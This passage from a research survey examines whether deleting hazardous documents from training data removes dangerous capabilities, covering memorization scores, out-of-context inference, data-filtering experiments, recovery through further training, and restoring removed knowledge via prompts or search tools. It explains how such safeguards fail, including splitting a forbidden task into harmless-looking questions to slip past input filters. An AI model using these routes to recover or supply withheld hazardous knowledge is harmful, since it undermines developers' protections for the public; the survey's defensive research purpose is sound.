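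Comparing two independent searches takes less reading and gives an estimate of how many documents both missed. Suppose a keyword search finds 40 recipe documents and a classifier finds 50, with 20 in common. The classifier found half of the keyword search's documents, so if it also found half of all the recipe documents, there are about 100 in total. The two searches together found 70, so they missed about 30. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same documents, such as those in another language. The auditor could also plant harmless test documents in the corpus and count how many the developer's search finds, but this only measures how well the search finds documents disguised in ways the auditor thought of.

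Reading or searching the documents is unlikely to reveal that two innocent-looking chemistry texts together teach a hazardous capability. To find out, the auditor would have to train a model on the retain set (the data left after deletion) and test it for the capability. If the model has the capability, the deletion has failed. If a small model doesn't show it, a larger one might still learn it from the same data.

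## Memorized and generalized knowledge

The source premise requires that a model trained without the deleted documents lacks the hazardous capability. This is plausible for knowledge that a model can get only from those documents, but false for knowledge it can also get from the rest of the data. The *memorization score* measures this difference for a single training example.

### The memorization score

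Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the score for a training algorithm *A*, a dataset *D* and an example *i* with input $x_i$ and answer $y_i$:

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = P_{h \sim A(D)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - P_{h \sim A(D \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here *h* is a trained model. The first term is the chance that a model trained on the full dataset gets the example right, and the second is the chance for a model trained without that example. Feldman suggests calling an example memorized if the difference exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

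Perfectly deleting example *i* produces models with the same distribution as *A*(*D* \ *i*), so accuracy on the example falls to exactly the second term of the memorization score. The score is therefore the accuracy lost through perfect deletion. It is also the example's leave-one-out influence when the example itself is the test point.

Suppose only one document gives the temperature at which a fictional compound decomposes, while thousands imply that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level.

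| Fact | Accuracy with the document | Accuracy after perfect deletion | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition temperature (rare) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Boiling on a mountain (well supported) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The same deletion procedure almost eliminates one fact and barely affects the other. Suppose the developer cheats by returning the original model unchanged. On the rare fact, that model is right 19 times as often as the retrained reference, which rules out any certificate with a delta of 0 and an epsilon below about 2.9. On the well-supported fact, the largest discrepancy is in the error rate, which is 0.05 for the original model and 0.10 for the reference. An epsilon of 0.7 allows that difference, so judging by this question alone, the developer could meet the guarantee without deleting anything.

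Differential privacy limits every example's score in advance. With a delta of 0, no score can exceed 0.05 if epsilon is 0.1, or 0.46 if epsilon is 1. Feldman cites a privately trained network that classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the same network trained without privacy. A model can evidently classify digits accurately with little memorization of individual ones. Privacy reduced accuracy more on photographs of house numbers, from 92.8% to 82.7%.

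Feldman also shows that the average score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. A classifier that gets 98% of its training examples right and 78% of new ones has an average score of 0.20. If one training example were deleted and the classifier retrained without it, the classifier would still get that example right about 78% of the time, on average.

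### Why models memorize rare facts

In Feldman's account, a category like "birds" consists of many subpopulations, such as one species photographed from one angle. A few are common and many are rare. A learning algorithm often can't predict a subpopulation's label until it has been trained on at least one member. With exactly one example, it can't distinguish a subpopulation so rare that it will never come up again from one that appears about once in a dataset of that size. To do well on the second kind, it has to memorize the examples from both.

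Feldman proves a lower limit on the error of an algorithm that doesn't do this:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong})$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of an item that appears once in the data. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the samples are items that appear only once, and an algorithm that fits none of them loses around 7 percentage points of accuracy. If an example has many similar neighbors, the algorithm can infer its label from them without memorizing it.

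This theory is about classification, but the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes an extension of the score to text, called counterfactual memorization. To estimate such scores, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and compare the models trained on an example with those that weren't. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) applies this method to 100 models trained to add up digits, using data in which the digit 9 was rare. Leaving out an example with a 9 raised the error on that example by 2.41 on average, far more than the typical training error, and by as much as 80.38. These values are on the scale of the training loss, so they can exceed 1.

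### From one document to a set

A safety team usually wants to delete many documents and test the model on a question that appears in none of them. The score extends naturally to a forget set *F* and a question *q*:

$$\text{mem}(F, q) = P_{h \sim A(D)}[h \text{ answers } q] - P_{h \sim A(D \setminus F)}[h \text{ answers } q]$$

A set's score can be much larger than the sum of its members' scores, because redundant documents each have a score of 0. In the ImageNet experiment by Alkhatib and colleagues, the forgotten images had an average score of 0.51. The remaining 33% accuracy came from what the classifier had learned from other images.

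For the source premise, the model's performance after deletion matters more than the score, which measures only the drop. A score of 0.50 could describe a fall from 0.95 to 0.45 or from 0.50 to 0. Deletion has the same effect in both cases, but the model lacks the answer only in the second. Similarly, a score near 0 could mean that the model can still give the answer or that it never could.

The remainder can be large because other documents state or jointly imply the fact, or because the model can work out the answer with a general skill.

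### When other documents state the fact

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted text from language models by retraining from scratch, the most reliable method available. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers removed all exact copies of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model.

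The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. Since the original models had completed all of them, the average score for the deleted set was in some cases as low as 0.60. Liu and colleagues then tried a much stricter filter, which removed any 50-token stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target. Models trained on the filtered text still completed about 1% of the sequences.

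Liu and colleagues searched the original data for passages similar to a random selection of the surviving sequences, and found near-duplicates for every one. The sequences that survived weak filters included famous quotations, while those that survived strict filters were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively generated the missing text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, notes that many of the memorized passages were software licenses and other boilerplate, which are likely to have many near-copies.

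The experiment is good evidence that deletion can miss copies, but not that models can reconstruct passages that are no longer in the data. The test was also narrow, because a model that could explain every step of a deleted recipe in its own words would have counted as having forgotten it.

Liu and colleagues also showed that models can learn a text from garbled copies of it. They took passages that the models had almost certainly never seen, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. They replaced about half the tokens in each version with random ones, which left no long run of the original. After a little training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original word for word. Models mostly failed to learn the text when it was cut into 25-token pieces surrounded by random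 tokens. Larger models generally recovered the text better. A filter that looks for shared strings could pass all 2,000 documents, though together they contain the whole passage.

CommonCanvas, the image generator that probably learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's snapshots, seems to be a similar case. Cooper and colleagues explain that a better search would not easily solve the problem, because removing all copyrighted pictures of Spiderman would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything connected with comic books, spiders, and the colors red and blue might work, but it would also remove a lot of unobjectionable data.

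Cooper and colleagues also reject an argument that a defendant in a copyright case might make from retraining. The company could retrain its model without an artist's picture, show that the model still draws the character, and argue that the picture therefore did not cause the output. This argument relies on the picture's low memorization score, which shows only that the model didn't need that particular file. The model may still have learned the character from the artist's work, because the remaining data may include copies of the picture or works derived from it.

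### When the remaining documents imply the fact

Deleting every statement of a fact isn't enough if the remaining documents imply it, as in the earlier example of Carlos's visit to Philadelphia.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a standard for such cases. Let *K* be the facts a model knew, *U* the facts it has lost, *R* a list of rules of deduction and *k* the target fact. The model has deeply unlearned *k* only if

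$$K \setminus U \nvdash_R k$$

which means that the rules in *R* cannot produce *k* from the facts that are left. Choosing which supporting premises to cut, a task that *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes, is the hitting-set problem again, with chains of facts in place of sets of documents. The standard can be too strict for a model that never puts the premises together, and too lenient for one that notices a regularity missing from the list of rules.

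In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models put premises together. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on thousands of short documents that each held one small clue to a fact that no document stated. They then asked the models about that fact in new ways, without showing them any clues or letting them reason step by step in writing.

In one task, the documents gave distances between well-known cities and five hidden ones (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), which had names like "City 50337" for Paris. Each hidden city had 5,045 clues. The researchers added some noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no nearby landmark would reveal the answer. When asked which city a name stood for, GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time on average across the five cities. It also gave a probability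 of 57% to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries.

| Task | Clue in each document | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction to a known city | Which city it is | GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Result of flipping a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but answers separated a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
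| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The formula | GPT-3.5 could write code for most of 19 simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |

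The coin results are the clearest evidence that the models combined many documents. Distinguishing a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the memorization score of any single flip must be tiny. A developer who searched this training data for statements of the hidden facts would find none, so the forget set would be empty and the retrained reference would have learned exactly what the original model did.

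Putting up to 200 clues in the prompt worked less well than training on them in every task, and failed completely in three. Going from 10 clues to 200 hardly helped, so a shortage of clues probably wasn't the reason. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models most likely worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the clues and combining them when asked.

They also stress that the ability was unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of questions, particularly for complex structures like the mixture of functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, which suggests that smaller or weaker models are worse at this. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer anything relevant to safety this way, because it would take much more complex reasoning. That judgment is now more than two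 years old and applies to models far weaker than today's.

Their training data were also unusually helpful. Each set focused on a few hidden facts and gave most of them a consistent name, whereas clues to a dangerous procedure would be scattered among millions of irrelevant pages. Treutlein and colleagues note that the variety of real training data could make inferring hidden facts harder or easier. Since the models already knew geography, the Paris result shows that a model can attach a new name to a familiar place, which is easier than discovering an unfamiliar procedure.

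Later work has found the ability in other settings, though it is still inconsistent. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, taught GPT-4o the names and habits of three fictional chatbots without showing it any of their conversations. They then showed it sample answers in the prompt and asked its name. It reliably recognized only Pangolin, which always answers in German. After seeing answers made mostly of words beginning with vowels, it became less likely to name Axolotl, the chatbot with that habit. It was better at describing the habits than at naming the chatbots.

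The descriptions still had an effect later. When Imran and colleagues trained models step by step on vowel-heavy answers, a model already trained on descriptions of Axolotl adopted the habit more fully than one that wasn't. Documents that don't give a model an ability outright may therefore make that ability easier to train in afterward, which matters for durability.

Models can also draw broad conclusions from narrow training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes several 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues. In one, a model trained on examples of insecure code could report that the code it writes is insecure. In another, a model that had learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. These experiments give reason to doubt that a model knows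 only what its documents say, although none of them involved deleting a hazardous fact.

### When the answer rests on a general skill

A model that can do arithmetic can work out that (7 − 4) × 7 = 21 without having seen the equation in training. Deleting every document that contains the equation would make almost no difference, because the model learned the method from many other calculations.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference between facts and skills in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions to estimate how much each of 5 million training documents contributed to the models' answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that needed simple mathematics, such as finding the slope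 of a line through two points.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents that contained steps of the solution, but none of these ranked in the top 500. The high-ranking documents often showed how to solve that kind of problem, in formulas or code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Individual documents also tended to contribute less to mathematical answers than to factual ones.

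If this is right, no short list of documents accounts for a skill. To remove the ability to calculate slopes, a developer might have to delete a large share of the algebra and programming in the corpus, and the model would also lose many other abilities. Worked solutions to particular slope problems would have memorization scores close to 0.

The evidence is indirect, however, because Ruis and colleagues did not remove any pretraining documents and retrain. They did check the method on fine-tuning data, where removing the documents it ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, so rare documents outside it could have mattered more, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such basic mathematics. There was also a contrary result. In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated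 in the top documents for mathematical questions than for factual ones, which they suggest may be because a model has to see a fact several times to memorize it.

Working out why a chemical reaction failed is much more complicated than finding a slope. It probably draws on even more documents, but it may also depend on specialized experience that few of them describe.

### Knowledge that deletion does remove

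The same experiments give some support for deleting hazardous documents. Factual answers in Ruis and colleagues' study depended on specific, infrequent documents, and Feldman's theory explains why facts that appear only once are hard to infer from anything else. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a strict enough filter removed about 99% of the memorized text. Models may also depend on specific documents for specialized protocols, exact parameters and practical details known to a few experts, but this is an inference, because these studies tested image labels, trivia, web text and school mathematics, not laboratory procedures.

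Deletion would work less well the more the remaining data narrows down the missing details. Suppose a recipe has five settings, each with ten equally plausible values. A model that has lost the recipe would get all five right once in 100,000 tries on average. If ordinary chemistry texts narrow each setting to two values, it would succeed once in 32. If slightly wrong settings still produce the compound, the odds of success are even higher.

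Tacit knowledge, such as how a mixture should look before the next step, is a special case because practitioners seldom write it down. If only two laboratory blogs describe it, deleting them may remove it from the model. But deletion can't explain the absence of knowledge that nobody has written down, because the model could not have learned it from text.

Losing a rare fact also doesn't always disable the capability that uses it. A model that can't supply the right temperature can still list six to try, and a user with a laboratory might find the right one in an afternoon. That delay may not matter, but deletion achieves much more if trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous. A capability that needs several rare facts at once is the easiest to remove, since deleting any one of them is enough if neither the model nor its user can replace it.

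Deleting rare facts should do little damage to the model's other abilities, because few other answers depend on them. But certified methods that approximate retraining have the most trouble with the documents that contain these facts. A fact with a memorization score of 0.90 has a large effect on the model, so an approximate method has to make a large correction or add enough noise to hide that effect.

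## Experiments with models that never saw the hazardous documents

Because a filtered model is itself the retrained reference, tests on filtered models measure the most that perfect deletion could achieve.

### Removing biothreat papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on all the data, while others were trained only on documents that passed a filter meant to exclude text related to biological threats.

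To build the filter, the researchers had another language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers that experts had linked to the hazard. They kept 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strict version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In less strict versions, a trained classifier reviewed flagged documents and restored some. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

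On a set of labeled documents, the word list caught 98% of those related to the hazard, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share was probably much lower in the real corpus, where relevant documents are rarer. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, which makes it more believable that they removed the hazardous documents.

A model can score 46% on the biology questions in WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers made two harder versions. For the first, they dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In the second, the model gives each answer a probability without seeing the others, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

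| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 25% |
| WMDP biology, without the 405 guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| WMDP biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | Varies |

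The two harder versions of the test support different conclusions about the filtered model. It kept more than half of the unfiltered model's above-chance score when it could compare the options, and none of it when it couldn't. Cues in the options probably explain much of this difference, because a question stayed in the test if even one of the three models failed to guess it.

Another result suggests that cues matter. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biothreats, the models' WMDP scores often rose. The documents shouldn't have taught correct answers, so the researchers suspect that biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting cues. The researchers also tested whether a filtered model scored lower because it was less used to multiple-choice questions. Training it and the unfiltered model on about 99,000 questions from other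 sources raised each score by about 2 points, so the gap remained.

A model that scores at chance may still know a few of the answers. The version with separate scoring has 1,076 questions, so luck can easily move the result by 2.6 percentage points either way. A model that knew 2% of the answers and guessed the rest could still have scored 24.4%.

General ability hardly declined, and the average score on general tests even rose to 57.9% when the classifier reviewed documents in the final stage. However, losing specialized virology knowledge would barely affect scores on such broad tests, and that loss might matter to a vaccine researcher.

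Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a model that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed. These variants didn't consistently resist harmful further training better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to write something toxic. This fits the evidence that deletion removes rare facts more easily than general skills.

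### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. At the threshold they chose, the WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which left two-thirds of the margin in place.

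The experiment provides little evidence of how well filtering would work on a knowledgeable model, because the unfiltered model had so little knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues give its size only as "medium". They also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. The most accurate classifier they scored was a large model prompted with written rules. Yet when they used it as a second check on flagged documents, the filtered model did slightly better on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They had measured accuracy on documents written by a language model, which may differ from real web pages.

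### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter discards harmless text along with hazardous text. Rathi and Radford compared it with a filter that works on single tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the stronger version of the token filter, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict the placeholder. The rest of the document stayed in the training data.

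Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured each model's loss on medical papers, which is how badly it predicts the next token. They then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With token filtering, the fraction fell to one seven-thousandth.

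The larger figure, a slowdown of 7,000, is less certain because it probably depends on extending the trend beyond the models the researchers trained. Under their training recipe, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model would have taken only about 870 times as much computation to train as the smallest.

Filtering had a large effect on other tests. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. When answering common health questions in their own words, token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". Document filtering affected these answers less. These small models could not work out much medicine from biology and everyday text, which is good evidence for the source premise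 at this size.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. In their explanation, larger models gain more from learning the subject itself, so filtering lowers their performance on it more.

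These comparisons are with an unfiltered model of the same size. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still became better at predicting medical text as their size increased, but more slowly than the unfiltered models did. A large filtered model can perform much worse than an unfiltered model of the same size and still perform better than a small unfiltered one.

### Using the hazardous documents during training

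Some methods train a model on the hazardous documents but try to prevent it from retaining what it learns from them. Roland and colleagues add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, training on a subject's documents always updates its module, but updates the shared weights only about half the time. Switching off a module then gives a model much like one trained on data filtered to remove that subject. A single training run can replace five such filtered models, which would let a developer offer virology capabilities to approved laboratories and withhold them from everyone else.

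The modules were particularly useful when many documents had no label. Roland and colleagues labeled only half the training data and treated the rest as ordinary text when filtering. The filtered models were as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for the models with modules. The researchers think that once a module specializes in a subject, training on unlabeled documents about that subject also mostly changes the module.

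Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, instead train against the documents. They first remove the most medical fifth of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they add one step that makes text from the most medical of the removed documents less likely. This suppression made their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, much worse at medical questions than filtering alone did. It also made the model somewhat worse at biology, but barely affected general text prediction.

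They then measured the *recovery cost*, the amount of data, computation or effort needed to give a model an ability it lacks. The model trained on filtered documents needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Even that larger amount is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the suppressed model.

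A developer ordered to delete the medical documents couldn't rely on suppression, because those documents shape the released model. Switching off a module doesn't count as certified removal either, because documents on its subject also updated the shared weights. Glarou and Jaggi achieved better durability by giving up the match with the retrained reference.

### Why recovery figures differ so widely

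O'Brien and colleagues got far more encouraging results. They trained their models further on 24,453 documents related to biothreats, including papers the WMDP questions were based on. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but didn't raise the filtered models' scores, as expected if those models had no masked knowledge.

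In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. When they filtered biology out of the training data, the model had to be trained on 85 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model's loss. When they instead used the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, this took 13 million tokens.

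| What the developer removed | Parameters | What had to recover | Tokens of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical documents | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million |
| Medical tokens | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.23 million |
| Medical documents, with suppression | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 2.09 million |
| Biology articles | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | 85 million |
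| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | 92 million |
| Documents with biothreat terms | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Still resistant at about 300 million |

The figures for removing medical documents and biology articles differ by a factor of 850, even though both come from fairly small models and both use loss. The choice of text probably explains much of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, but they set the threshold by its loss on medical research papers. A little training on such papers teaches a model their stock phrases and layout, which lowers the loss without teaching it much medicine. Only the filtered model gets that benefit. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on encyclopedia articles about biology, so the filtered model could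 gain little from learning their style.

Suppression resisted recovery nine times as long as token filtering when measured by loss on medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked how well the models predicted the correct answers to medical questions, which is a more direct measure of medical knowledge. On this measure, however, the suppressed and token-filtered models were about equally good after about 16 million tokens of further training.

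Accuracy can recover more slowly than loss because it depends on particular facts. Almost any medical paper helps a model predict the vocabulary of other medical papers. But to answer a question about one mutation in one virus, the model needs a document that states or implies the answer, and it may have to train on that document several times. O'Brien and colleagues' model went through the recovery documents only twice. A more capable model might have learned more from them.

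The threshold matters as well. A model with a small deficit may need little training to close it, and document filtering left Glarou and Jaggi's model with a much smaller deficit in medicine than suppression did. But a large deficit doesn't always take a lot of training to close. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a model treated with Li and colleagues' unlearning method started out far worse at medical text than the filtered models. Its loss then fell quickly, and at 1.8 billion parameters it reached the unfiltered model's level with one-thirteenth of the tokens that a token-filtered model needed. If the threshold is a particular level of loss, the result also depends on how good the unfiltered model was.

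The breadth of the filtered subject can raise or lower the figures. Restoring all of medicine requires more teaching than restoring a few facts about viruses. But a broad subject also overlaps more with the remaining data, which makes it easier to relearn. Medicine shares much of its vocabulary with biology, which Glarou and Jaggi tried to preserve, and many everyday web pages mention health. These studies differed in subject, model and measure, so they can't show how much breadth matters by itself.

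O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training at 300 million tokens, so that figure doesn't show how much training it would take to recover the capability. They point out that continuing for a few thousand more steps would cost very little. Good data might be harder to obtain, since producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. Any measured amount of training is only an upper limit on the minimum needed, because someone may find a more efficient way to train. Users also don't always need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions about biothreats.

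### What these results leave open about frontier models

None of these experiments began with a model known to be able to give real help with a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on WMDP biology, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to study truly dangerous abilities. The experiments therefore show that filtering can remove knowledge related to a hazard, but not that it can remove a hazardous capability.

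Multiple-choice tests mostly measure whether a model can recognize a fact. Helping someone in a laboratory could also require planning, interpreting images, using software and working out why an experiment failed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover such abilities. A filtered model that scores at chance on direct questions might still work out some of the answers if it could reason at length, especially if it knew the surrounding science well.

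Filtering might also become less effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the favorable trend could reverse if sufficiently capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. The number of missed examples may grow too. A filter that catches 98% of relevant documents misses 20 in a corpus that contains 1,000 of them and 600 in a corpus that contains 30,000. Roland and colleagues found results that make an immediate reversal seem unlikely at a few billion parameters, but they don't know whether the trend continues at frontier scale.

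The recovery results raise a similar concern. After document filtering, Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed 0.13 million tokens to match the unfiltered model's medical loss. Their largest model was nine times the size and had trained on about nine times as much text, but it needed only 0.10 million. If this pattern held for much larger models, restoring the knowledge would take roughly the same effort while the models became more useful to an attacker. With suppression, the number of tokens needed rose from 0.39 million for the smallest model to 2.09 million for the largest.

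Large training runs are expensive and researchers seldom repeat them, so it is also unclear how much results vary between runs. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained with a single random seed, and Roland and colleagues trained their models of 2 billion parameters and above only once. If one run in ten would produce a model with some unwanted skill, an experiment with a single run would miss it 90% of the time.

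A direct test of the source premise would compare a filtered frontier model with an unfiltered one that is known to be dangerous. The developer would have to build the dangerous model and keep it secure. Even then, the result would apply only to models similar to those tested.

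## Knowledge a model produces while it is being used

After release, a filtered model can still use information that was never in its training data. It can read a document in the prompt, look one up with a search tool, or work out something nobody has published. Prompts and search tools test the durability premise, which is that nobody can easily supply what the model lacks. Original discoveries test the source premise, because a model trained without the hazardous documents may reach the same knowledge on its own.

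### Defining a deleted concept again

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even exact deletion cannot by itself stop a model from helping with a forbidden task. Their premise is that complex concepts consist of simpler ones. In their example, something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

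Suppose the developer forbids the concept "tiger" and deletes it perfectly. The argument's second premise is that the model keeps the simpler concepts because permitted tasks require them. Without "big" or "striped", the model could no longer recognize zebras, and without "ear", "eye" or "tail", it could no longer recognize cats.

The last premise is that language models can learn from their context, which means they can often do an unfamiliar task from a description in the prompt, with no change to their weights. A user can therefore write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after deletion and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, they argue that an adversary can find a prompt for which

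$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

Exact deletion doesn't stop a model from learning the deleted information from a prompt. A model retrained without any mention of tigers can still learn what a tiger is if the prompt defines it. A certificate even guarantees that the released model shares this weakness, because it limits how much that model can differ from the retrained one on any test, including one with a definition in the prompt.

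The paper reports no experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on how well its premises describe a particular hazard. The first premise fits a concept like "tiger" better than it fits arbitrary details. Anyone can define a tiger in a few words because the model already has the concepts the definition uses. But the exact temperature at which a compound decomposes usually can't be worked out from a short definition, so somebody has to supply the number.

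Shumailov and colleagues also give a more realistic example. A developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, and a user then describes a substance with the right properties under another name. The prompt contains only a goal, and the model derives a recipe from chemistry in the retain set. The source premise had failed before anyone wrote the prompt, because the developer had deleted only the word, so the chemistry was still in the training data. Removing all 100 recipe documents in the running example would be a much stronger deletion.

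### What the user has to bring

The recipe from the discussion of rare facts has five unknown settings. Identifying them takes about 16.6 bits of information, or only 5 bits if ordinary chemistry texts have narrowed the choices. The user has to supply the missing information or find it by trial and error. Only a user who already has this information can put it in a prompt, and that user loses nothing when the developer deletes the recipe.

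The formula for ununlearning is a poor test of harm because a program that only repeats its prompt satisfies it whenever the prompt contains the answer. A safety team should compare what a person can do with the model to what that person could do without it, rather than compare the outputs of two models as Shumailov and colleagues do.

The model may still help a lot with material the user supplies. A user can have a research paper without understanding it, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biothreats when the prompt included an abstract. Given a recipe, a capable model might explain the steps, adapt them to the available equipment or suggest why a batch failed. This help depends mostly on general skills, which deletion leaves intact.

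| What the user supplies | What the model may add | What deletion still withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Anything it can derive from permitted knowledge | Details it can't derive |
| A goal and some of the details | The remaining details, if they follow from the others | Details that neither the user nor the model has |
| The whole recipe | Explanation, adaptation and troubleshooting | Nothing in the recipe |
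| Access to a search tool | The recipe itself, if the tool can find it, and help with using it | Only what the search can't find |

Search tools weaken deletion the most, because the user no longer needs to have the document or even know that it exists. Shumailov and colleagues count information available for retrieval as part of a model's knowledge. By that definition, deleting a page from the training set removes little knowledge if the page is still online, as many are. A developer that runs the search tool can block hazardous results, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can connect it to any search engine. Deletion remains more useful for documents that were never public or are no longer online.

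Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, but they don't expect filters to be reliable either. Whether a question is dangerous can depend on the context, and an attacker can split a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless. Refusals also reveal information, because when a model refuses to explain one particular recipe, the user learns which recipe is worth pursuing.

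### Findings that no document contained

The missing knowledge discussed so far existed in writing somewhere. In 2026, AI models also found hazardous knowledge that, as far as anyone has disclosed, nobody had written down.

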